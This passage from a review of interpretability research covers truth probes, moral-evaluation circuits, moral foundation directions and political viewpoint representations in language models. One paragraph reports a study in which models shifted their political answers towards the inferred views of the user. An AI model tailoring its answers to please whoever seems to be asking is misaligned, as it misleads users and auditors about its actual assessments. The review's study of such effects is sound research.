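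To explain this pattern, they modelled each probe as relying on several subspaces, each shared by a particular set of kinds. Let w_{A,c} be how much a probe trained on kind A relies on the subspace shared by the set c. Its performance on kind B, measured as AUROC above chance, is then roughly

P(A, B) ≈ Σ w_{A,c}, summed over every set c that contains both A and B.

Erasing a third kind of truth removes the contribution of every subspace that kind uses. For instance, if definitional and ethical truth overlap mainly in a subspace that logical truth also uses, erasing logical truth should stop a definitional probe from working on ethics. When the researchers fitted this model, most of the capacity went to subspaces shared by three to six kinds, including one shared by ethical, definitional and logical truth. The specific groupings are tentative because the fit assumes that contributions add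 up and penalises using many subspaces. The results still make it plausible that moral and factual judgements share part of their representation but not all of it.

### Do the shared directions affect answers?

Ying and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

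log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

before and after shifting the model's internal state at layer 15 along a truth direction. A rise means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly.

Directions specific to one kind of data raised the log-odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. This means the odds rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. The changes were larger (+0.10 and −0.11) when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

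These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers. They suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with agreeing with the user. Alternatively, the general direction may be only a sum of specific directions, in which case it could help detect falsehoods without helping to produce the model's answers.

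All the questions were factual, so we don't know whether shifting a model along a factual direction would change its answer about lying to a jury, or whether the ethical direction would affect moral answers more.

### Approval as an alternative explanation

A probe could transfer from facts to ethics because it detects something positive that true statements and good actions share. That could be tone (whether the text describes something good or bad) or assent (whether the model represents the claim as correct). The two differ for a sentence like "Influenza killed millions of people in 1918", which describes something terrible but which an informed person would accept.

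Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found evidence in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models represent "good" and "true" along a shared axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. At layer 28, the states' positions along this direction correlated with the model's choices at 0.89.

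Next, they asked the model to judge statements about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b", and fitted a separate direction to those hidden states. Positions along the two directions correlated at 0.995. For words with positive or negative meanings, such as "gain" and "loss", the value direction correlated at 0.964 with a direction fitted to the words.

Like Mahalanobis similarity, these correlations compare scores rather than directions. If true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will give highly correlated scores, even if the directions are far apart. Lu and colleagues also used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model was about to answer "support" or "oppose" in one task and "right" or "wrong" in the other. The axis could therefore represent whether the model is about to give a favourable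 answer. Ying and colleagues' probes instead used hidden states from already-written statements.

Steering provides stronger evidence. When Lu and colleagues shifted the model along the value direction, its yes-or-no answers to factual questions changed, and its reasoning changed to match. It once argued that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary because "i" comes before "h". In smaller models, the direction matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones. Both findings suggest that the direction tracks whether the model agrees with a statement more than whether the statement is true. This could explain why a factual probe works on moral judgements that the model accepts.

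There is separate evidence that moral tone affects models' judgements where it should be irrelevant. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences describing actions from very good to very bad, and made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The correlation between grammar and morality ratings was 0.05 for humans and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. The model gave the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

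Immoral content lowered the grammar ratings, but bad grammar hardly changed the moral ones. Cho and colleagues found the same overlap in the hidden states. When they reversed the moral direction during the grammar task, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to the human ones. To check whether the model was simply giving low ratings to unusual text, they used sentences matched for predictability, and the correlation was still 0.40. The closed commercial models did not mix up grammar and morality, although some mixed up morality and price.

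Cho and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the many uses of words like "good" in training text. "This is wrong" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that an action is immoral or that a statement is false, and it is also one of the two replies in FLEED's ethical examples. A model might represent the two meanings similarly because they share a word. But *Value Entanglement* did not test factual truth, so it shows only that moral tone can spread into another kind of judgement, not that this spread explains the transfer between facts and ethics.

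### True statements about terrible events

To separate truth from tone, researchers could borrow the design of Cho and colleagues and vary the two independently. They would train a probe on neutral facts, such as city locations, and test it on true and false statements about good and terrible events. The table shows how three hypothetical probes would score these statements. The first detects only truth, adding 5 for a true statement and subtracting 5 for a false one. The second detects only tone, adding 1 for a good event and subtracting 1 for a terrible one. The third does both.

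| Statement | Truth only | Tone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination eradicated smallpox (true, good) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Influenza killed millions of people in 1918 (true, terrible) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Vaccination eradicated influenza (false, good) | −5 | 1 | −4 |
| Smallpox killed millions of people in 2018 (false, terrible) | −5 | −1 | −6 |

The most informative comparison is between true statements about terrible events and false statements about good ones. A probe that detects truth should give the true statements higher scores, with an AUROC near 1, while a probe that detects tone should have an AUROC near 0.

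Passing this test would not be enough. The probe that detects both truth and tone also scores every true statement above every false one. Suppose researchers apply it to moral examples in which every reply is correct and the label depends on whether the action is acceptable. The probe gives acceptable actions 6 and unacceptable ones 4, so its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, even though tone contributes only a fifth as much to its scores as truth does. A slight sensitivity to tone could therefore produce excellent transfer to ethics.

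The researchers would therefore also need to remove tone and test the moral examples again. They could estimate a tone direction by subtracting the average hidden state for terrible events from the average for good ones, using equal numbers of true and false statements in each group. They would then remove this direction from the hidden states, following Ying and colleagues, and apply the factual probe again. If the probe still worked on moral statements, tone would be an unlikely explanation for its success. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret, because removing the difference between good and bad events might also remove information the model needs for moral judgements. Removing the direction once may also not be enough, since Cho and colleagues got reliable results only when they reversed a direction instead of just removing it.

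The variety of moral examples also matters. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concerns, such as harm and loyalty, and found that their directions overlapped but remained distinct. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model reduced ethics to a single good-or-bad dimension, probes would transfer equally well between ethical frameworks. Similarly, a factual probe that relied on general tone should work about equally well on harm, loyalty and the other concerns. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) includes normative but barely moral judgements in its controls. It would also help to include such judgements when testing truth probes, for example "This is wrong" said of a chess move.

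None of these tests would show whether a probe detects truth or only what the model accepts, because a model that accepts that influenza killed millions will also accept that lying to a jury is wrong. For factual claims, researchers could separate the two by testing the probe on common misconceptions that the model accepts, but there is no agreed list of moral misconceptions.

Researchers could still test whether disagreement itself weakens the transfer. They would collect actions that range from almost universally condemned to evenly disputed, as measured by surveys, and keep the replies "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong". If the model consistently gives one reply for an action, they would label that reply as its default belief. They would leave out actions for which it gives no consistent reply. They could then check whether a factual probe matches these labels less often as disagreement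 grows.

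## How models form moral verdicts internally

A language model might have a separate process for moral questions, or it might use one process to evaluate anything that can be good or bad, including table manners and bad luck. If it uses one process, a probe's score for "eating meat is wrong" may show only that the model evaluates something favourably or unfavourably, not that it represents the claim as true.

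In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini studied moral verdicts in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, and the other half were the same models after further training. The parts of these models that produced moral verdicts also produced verdicts about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the use of evidence.

### Copying one head's output at a time

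Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into later ones. To find the heads that affect a moral verdict, Liga and colleagues used patching, as Marks and Tegmark had done with the statement about Chicago. They gave a model two prompts that differed in only a few tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same prompt with "Mocking". For each, they added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, including "right" and "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones:

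S = P(positive words) − P(negative words)

They then ran the "Mocking" prompt again with one head's output copied from the "Comforting" run. That head's effect, e, is the resulting change in S. Suppose the positive words have a total probability of 0.10 and the negative ones 0.60, so S is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. If copying the head's output raises S to −0.38, e is 0.12.

These raw effects can be misleading. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on control pairs about neutral matters such as the weather. But the control pairs also differed in their final words, such as "is typically", and in their answer words. The average effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times that on these controls, but 1.03 times that on other normative pairs when Liga and colleagues used the same format for both.

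They therefore measured each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

share of head h = |e_h| / Σ |e_j|

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 on a moral pair and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on an etiquette pair. The first head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total effect is 60% on both pairs.

In each model, Liga and colleagues selected the ten heads whose effects differed most between 73 moral pairs and 32 controls. They then tested these heads on new pairs, which five annotators had rated without knowing the intended categories. They kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended version as better and at least four agreed on whether the difference was moral, a matter of some other norm, or neither. This left 227 pairs:

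| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
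| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

Each pair appeared once with "is morally" at the end and once with only "is". Two example sentences came first, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad, to make the model likely to continue with an evaluative word.

### The same heads for morality and manners

The ten heads did not have a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic ones, as they would if they were specific to morality. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share averaged 1.00 across the models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads weren't just responding to the word "morally", since their share without it was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

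The heads' share was about a fifth larger on these non-moral norms than on descriptive pairs, which are all about things. To test whether this was because the normative pairs involve someone's conduct, Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones. The heads therefore seem to be part of a general evaluation circuit that models use even when nobody has done anything right or wrong.

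Removing the heads weakened moral and other verdicts by similar amounts. When Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average, the difference in S between the two versions of a pair shrank by a median of 23% for moral pairs and 28% for other norms. They also tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the dataset that Ying and colleagues used for their moral examples. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The effect is therefore not limited to phrases that Liga and colleagues wrote themselves.

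A single direction can also shift all these verdicts. Liga and colleagues computed it from the non-moral normative pairs, which cover topics such as camping trips and party manners, by subtracting the average hidden state for the worse versions from the average for the better versions. Adding this direction to the hidden states made all 14 models evaluate moral, normative and descriptive phrases more favourably. For example, it can make a model judge mocking a child less harshly.

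However, most of these experiments measure the probabilities of words like "good" and "bad", so the circuit might partly serve to choose between such words. Liga and colleagues tested this by having the models choose between the two versions of each pair, labeled A and B. Removing the ten heads weakened the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but the effect was larger than that of every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. In the other eight, the evidence for a general circuit is limited to verdicts expressed in evaluative words. The chat models also received plain text to complete, without their usual conversation format, so they may behave differently when answering a user.

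The models represent which standard applies. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. Topic alone does not explain this. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of phrases that differed only in who would bear the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral version in 90% of these sets.

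But this information has little effect on the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the direction associated with moral words. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and other verdicts by less or not at all.

### "Moral" features that detect a word

Researchers also look for moral concepts with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set. Liga and colleagues searched 14 such sets and found 37 to 222 features in each that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these features detected the word "morally".

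They showed this by swapping the last words of the prompts. In one set of features from Llama 3.2 1B, the average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally". On the new pairs, descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Ending the prompt in "ethically" produced about four-fifths as much activation as "morally", and "socially" about half as much. Starting the prompt with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect, so the position of the word matters too.

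Some autoencoder features respond to moral content. When Liga and colleagues selected features by comparing moral pairs with other normative pairs, most of the resulting sets responded much more to moral phrases than to descriptive ones. But the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed other moral features.

A linear probe could also separate moral from factual statements by vocabulary alone if every moral statement in its training data contains "wrong" or "immoral" and no factual statement does. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for moral concerns were about 94% to 100% accurate at the first layer of a small model, before most of the processing that combines words into a judgement, so their accuracy there could come largely from words typical of each concern. Non-moral judgements, such as "This is wrong" said of a chess move, would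 help control for this, as would moral statements without evaluative words.

### Moral foundations as directions

Other researchers have looked for separate moral directions, mostly using Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied the first five in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and about 200 breaches of social convention as a control. To get a direction for care, for instance, they subtracted the average hidden state for the control scenarios from the average for the care scenarios.

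Differences in tone probably don't explain these directions. The loyalty scenarios scored as more positive than the controls on an automatic sentiment measure, and the authority scenarios scored as more negative, so the moral scenarios weren't consistently more negative than the controls.

Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts about its foundation from the baseline posts. But the separation was weak, with median AUROCs ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. These scores may be too high, because the researchers used the layer with the greatest separation in each case.

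Steering gave stronger results. Adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and the increase was nearly proportional to the steering strength in 68 of 70 cases. Yu and colleagues also steered models along the difference between care and authority and gave them a questionnaire based on a different theory of values. The predicted changes, such as more weight on universalism and less on tradition, occurred in 76% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. A general tendency to agree more could not have caused these changes, because Yu and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating from its answers.

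Reblitz-Richardson studied six moral foundations in three models from the OLMo family, matching each moral sentence with a similar neutral one. At a middle layer of the smallest model, the directions representing the six foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions representing six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. The moral directions therefore have something in common, which Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges could be emotional charge, because the controls did not include a set of emotional but non-moral sentences built in the same way.

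Both studies found separate directions for the moral foundations, but neither found the theory's usual division between concerns about individuals (such as care and fairness) and concerns about groups (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The studies differed in which foundations were close together. Yu and colleagues found loyalty and authority almost merged in all 14 models, and sanctity far from the others in 12. In Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, the most consistent grouping was care with sanctity, at 10 of 16 layers. The difference may come from the controls, since one study compared moral violations with breaches of convention and the other compared moral sentences with neutral ones.

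Several separate moral directions could coexist with a single evaluation circuit, because the studies measure different things. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral text from neutral text, and Yu and colleagues' directions separate one kind of violation from another, but neither separates right from wrong. A model could use one direction to represent that a situation involves loyalty and another to evaluate what someone did.

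One of Liga and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They subtracted the average hidden state for phrases about other norms from the average for moral phrases. Adding the resulting direction made all 14 models more likely to call something a moral matter. But when the prompt did not contain "morally", adding it made the models evaluate all phrases less favourably, including descriptive ones.

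The evidence is still mixed on how much the type of moral concern affects a model's answers. Yu and colleagues reliably changed questionnaire scores with foundation directions, but in Liga and colleagues' experiments, removing information about the standard changed moral verdicts by only a few per cent. The questionnaire covers general commitments, such as how much authority matters, so making a concern more prominent could directly change the answers, but it could have much less effect on whether a model prefers comforting a child to mocking one.

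### Evaluation and belief

Liga and colleagues' pairs, even the epistemic ones, are about conduct, such as whether someone checks a statistic, so their study did not test factual truth. The evidence that evaluation and factual judgement overlap comes mainly from Lu and colleagues, who found that steering a model along a direction derived from value judgements changes its answers to factual questions. Together, the two studies suggest that a truth probe trained on facts could partly follow a general good-or-bad direction. Such a probe would give moral claims high or low scores even if the model did not represent them as true or false.

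The claim "mocking a crying child is wrong" can help show whether a probe measures a model's acceptance of a claim or its evaluation of the act described, much as true statements about terrible events help separate truth from tone. If the model accepts the claim and disapproves of the act, the claim should score high on a probe for acceptance and low on a probe for evaluation of the act.

Some moral verdicts also shift with emotional tone. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions to descriptions of moral situations. Models generally rated an action as more acceptable when the added emotion was positive, such as pride, and less acceptable when it was negative, such as fear. These changes reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, while human annotators showed no such systematic shift. More capable models were less susceptible. Whether an emotion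 is positive or negative can't fully explain the effect, because remorse raised acceptability ratings and relief lowered them.

Moral evaluation can also affect price estimates, which are as unrelated to it as grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues asked models to estimate the value of objects mentioned in moral stories, such as the watch a nurse is wearing as the narrator donates a kidney. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with actual prices. Yet in the grammar experiment, its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with human ones. If the same happens with truth, the moral content of a factual claim could distort its truth score even in a model whose moral verdicts are reasonable.

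A well-argued answer doesn't prove that the model believes its verdict, because a model can argue reasonably for a position that researchers imposed on it. Lu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 14B write critical evaluations of controversial statements while they steered it along the value direction. As they increased the steering, the arguments and conclusions moved from opposition to support. At the strongest setting towards opposition, 66.7% of the responses still counted as soundly reasoned, compared with 36.7% at the strongest setting towards support.

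### Verdicts on disputed questions

The evidence for the general evaluation circuit comes from questions on which people largely agree. Liga and colleagues kept only pairs where at least four of the five annotators judged the same version better. This rule would probably have excluded a pair that divided people as evenly as the ethics of eating meat does. The ETHICS scenarios also have accepted answers.

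Reblitz-Richardson used 300 dilemmas that each set two moral foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, a probe was trained to separate dilemmas from neutral text. On average, the directions for the two foundations in a pair accounted for about 12% of that pair's dilemma direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations, and the two contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the foundations rather than a verdict. But the probes weren't trained to predict which side the model would take, so they could easily have missed a verdict.

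The closest test of disputed verdicts is Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). They gave 22 chat models 302 ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the dilemmas to emphasise the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or make the victims family members. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

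For Llama 3.1 8B, Sauter and Schirmer also calculated a direction for each type of change. They subtracted the hidden state for each original dilemma, h(x), from the one for the changed version, h(x′), and took a weighted average:

s = Σ wᵢ [h(xᵢ′) − h(xᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the increase in the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if the probability did not rise. On 32 dilemmas not used to compute the directions, adding s made the model respond more strongly to the changes, and subtracting it could cancel or reverse the response. Hidden states therefore contain directions that can influence verdicts on difficult moral questions, at least in this model. Because the weights favour cases in which the model became more willing to break a rule, s may partly represent a general willingness to break rules. Comparing s with Liga and colleagues' good-or-bad direction would help show whether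 the two kinds of verdict use the same pathway.

Liga and colleagues' patching method could also test disputed questions, since it does not require a correct answer. Researchers could compare "Ordering the beef stew is" with "Ordering the lentil stew is" and treat whichever the model rates more favourably as the better one. They would need pairs on which the model has a clear preference but people disagree, along with undisputed pairs on which its preference is similarly strong. If the ten heads accounted for a similar share of the effect on both kinds of pair, the model would probably be using the same circuit for disputed verdicts. A much smaller share on the disputed pairs would suggest that other parts of the model play a larger role in those verdicts.

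## How political viewpoints are represented

A language model can continue a sentence as either a Democratic or a Republican politician would, so its hidden states must contain information about political viewpoints. Researchers have found directions in these states that separate liberal from conservative viewpoints, and steering along them changes the positions that models argue for. These findings show that models represent who would make a claim, but not that they agree with the claim or represent it as true.

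### Predicting voting records

Political scientists use a method called DW-NOMINATE to place members of the US Congress on a left-right scale by how they vote. Members who often vote together get similar scores, and the main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the scores of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress as labels. They asked three chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write a statement by each politician, began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the output of every attention head.

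For each head, they fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here xᵢ is the head's output for politician i, yᵢ is the politician's voting score, and λ again sets the penalty on large weights. This probe predicts a position on a scale, unlike a truth probe, which assigns one of two labels.

For politicians left out of the training data, the scores predicted from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, and non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

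Much of this correlation could come from recognising each politician's party. In recent Congresses, nearly every Republican has voted to the right of nearly every Democrat. If the parties were equally large and didn't overlap, a probe that detected only party and ordered each party's members at random would reach a correlation of about 0.75. This correlation is higher, which suggests that the heads also contain some information about differences within each party.

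A control experiment supports this reading. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked models to reverse the letters in each politician's name, a task unrelated to politics. Probes on the best attention heads still predicted voting scores with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, about what knowing only each politician's party would give. With the original prompt, which asked for a political statement, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.88. The probes therefore rely heavily on what the model has learned about particular people, though the political prompt improves their predictions.

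Kim and colleagues also tested their probes on 400 news outlets, using prompts such as "Fox News reported that". Without further training, the probes produced scores that correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with slant ratings from politically balanced groups of analysts. The direction is therefore not specific to politicians, although the scores could again reflect what the model has learned about each outlet's reputation.

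### Learning from what politicians write

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on political text instead of names, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labelled with the author's party. Tam gave the tweets to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden states of each layer. The probes performed close to chance in the earliest layers and passed an AUROC of 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, the AUROC was 0.945, and 0.935 on tweets held out from training.

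When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, its accuracy was 64.4%. Comparing that accuracy directly with the probe's AUROC exaggerates the gap. The probe's average scores for Republican and Democratic tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores were bell-shaped, a single cut-off would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. The probe also learned from labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples. Even so, the hidden states seem to contain considerably more information about party than the model's answers do.

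A plain difference of means between Republican and Democratic tweets had an AUROC of only 0.715 at the same layer. Tam concludes that the representation of partisanship has several dimensions. But, as with Vicidomini's results, the trained probe may have scored higher only because it corrected for other features, here the topic and style of the tweets.

### Steering and invented quotations

A probe could detect partisanship that the model never uses, so both studies also steered their models. Kim and colleagues changed the output x of each of the most predictive heads to

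x + α σ θ

where θ holds the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output, and α sets the strength and side of the push. They generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues, with negative values of α for liberal essays and positive values for conservative ones. GPT-4o rated each essay's slant, after a check that its ratings closely matched those of ten people with mixed politics. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, α correlated with the rated slant at 0.61 in Llama 2 and at about 0.4 in the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. It also worked on a car workers' strike that took place after Llama 2's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating positions it had memorised.

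Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B on 150 prompts about contested issues. When the prompt was "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", leftward steering led the model to cite an Economic Policy Institute study that found higher earnings for about 41 million workers. Rightward steering led it to cite a study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that put the cost at about $1,200 a year for the average family.

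The steered model also invented quotations. When steered to the right and prompted with "Medicare for All would", it wrote that the policy would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this, and a forecast of a 20–30% tax increase, to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Other completions attributed statements to Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. The people are real, but Tam could not find a source for the statements. The model mostly chose speakers whose politics matched the steering direction, which suggests that the direction is closely tied to knowledge of who says what.

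Steering along the direction did not reliably shift the model's answers to the intended side. For the prompt "Repealing Obamacare would", steering left and steering right both produced arguments against repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, steering left produced text in which Obama called the idea a "grave threat", while steering right produced an argument that a court of 13 judges would be constitutional. Removing the direction did not always make the answers neutral. The model then described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy".

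Further training can also weaken the link between a political feature and the model's answers. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 prompts. The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the chat model described it as an outside observer would. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find features, including one for attacks on Joe Biden and one for progressive advocacy. Adding these features changed the base model's political completions but left the chat model's answers balanced.

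Tam concludes that the training cut the connection between political features and output without removing the features. However, steering along the full partisan direction changed the chat model's answers in *The Amplifying Mirror*, so the training can't have cut the connection completely.

The comparison also showed that a partisan score can measure style. The chat model's average score was on the Republican side, even though its answers were balanced. About two-thirds of that average was a constant that came from the tweets used to train the autoencoder. Most of the rest came from one feature that responded to numbered lists and formal citations, which were more common in Republican tweets.

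### Why one axis is too few

A single left-right direction treats political opinions as if they all came in two packages. Someone who supports both higher taxes on the rich and stricter policing has no obvious place on it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore used four dimensions:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
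| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Global cooperation | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Social | Progress | Tradition |

The researchers collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about them for each dimension. They then looked for directions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, one method found directions for economic equality (a left-wing concept) and civil authority (a right-wing one) with a cosine similarity of 0.85. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. The early overlap may have little to do with politics, because left- and right-leaning statements had nearly the same hidden states in the early layers. A direction found there could mostly reflect shared wording.

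The stronger evidence comes from testing the probes on a different kind of statement. A probe trained on a single left-right axis did well on new statements like those it was trained on, but its accuracy fell on statements from political questionnaires. Probes for the four separate dimensions stayed accurate on these too. GPT-4o wrote the training statements from keywords such as "equality" and "market", so some of the success on similar statements could come from vocabulary, but vocabulary doesn't explain the questionnaire results as easily.

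In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion by steering. Directions fitted to voting scores had a consistent effect when a model was detecting political bias, but generalised less well when it was simulating voters' preferences. The two tasks may therefore draw on partly separate representations.

Nourji tested the method of Kim and colleagues outside the US, on 695 members of the European Parliament from 15 countries, using left-right scores that political scientists had calculated from votes between 1999 and 2004. The best attention heads reached correlations of only 0.42 to 0.67. Probes for US Congresses from the same period reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data doesn't explain the gap. Training data probably contains less text about European politicians, especially in English, and a probe can't do well in a parliament with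 many parties just by telling two groups apart.

The same heads tended to be the most predictive for both parliaments, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings. But a head could gather information about politicians in general and still represent American and European ideology along different directions. Applying a probe trained on Congress directly to the European politicians would test whether the directions are the same.

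### Who says it, who believes it and whether it is true

A political scientist can predict how a senator will vote without sharing the senator's views. Similarly, a model could link "A $15 minimum wage reduces employment" with Republican speakers, decline to assert it when answering as a plain assistant, and represent the evidence as mixed. These are three separate facts about the model, and finding a political direction is evidence only about the first.

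Kim and colleagues labelled each training prompt with the voting record of the politician named in it, and Tam labelled each training tweet with its author's party. Neither set of labels depends on what the model would say when not writing as someone else, or on whether the text is accurate. A Republican's tweet gets the same label whether the unemployment figure in it is correct or invented.

Steering adds evidence that the representation influences what the model writes, and it can change what the current speaker endorses. But a model that calls Medicare for All a nightmare after being steered to the right may only be predicting how a conservative text would continue. A change in belief would be more plausible if the new position persisted after steering stopped, or if steering also changed the model's answers to related factual questions. Researchers could also apply a truth probe while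 they steer. Kozlowski and colleagues do something similar by scoring claims while a model plays a liberal or a conservative.

A chat model's default political views are also hard to establish. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies in which models leaned left, especially on polarised topics. Most of these studies used questionnaires, and Tam points out that these force a model to choose a side when it might otherwise describe both.

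The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models leaned left when the prompt gave no information about the user, but their answers moved right when the user was a conservative Republican. The models that had leaned furthest left moved the most.

Hu and colleagues found a related pattern inside a model. They asked it whether raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor would have a positive or negative social impact, and read off the most likely next word at each layer. When they steered the model towards right-wing views, the most likely word was "negative" in the middle layers but "subject" in the last two, which begins a reply that the question is subjective. They describe this as a gap between the model's internal intention and its output. However, the steering itself pushed the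 model towards "negative", so the result doesn't show that the model already held that view.

### Does training on truth produce a political lean?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that making a model better at recognising true statements changed which party's statements it favoured. This should not happen if political directions and truth directions are independent. The researchers studied reward models, which score text so that developers can use the scores to train other models. Three existing reward models, trained on people's preferences between answers, all gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones.

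Human preferences could easily contain a political lean, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. They trained models for each combination of three base model sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and four datasets: scientific facts, facts about people and places from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean was usually greater in larger models.

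The left-wing lean was strongest on labour unions and also clear on LGBTQ+ rights and renewable energy, but right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty and taxation. A model that simply added points to every left-wing statement would not produce this pattern.

One possible cause is political content in the training data. Fulay and colleagues found that it made up about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of each of the others. They removed the examples they found before training, so explicit political content probably explains little of the result.

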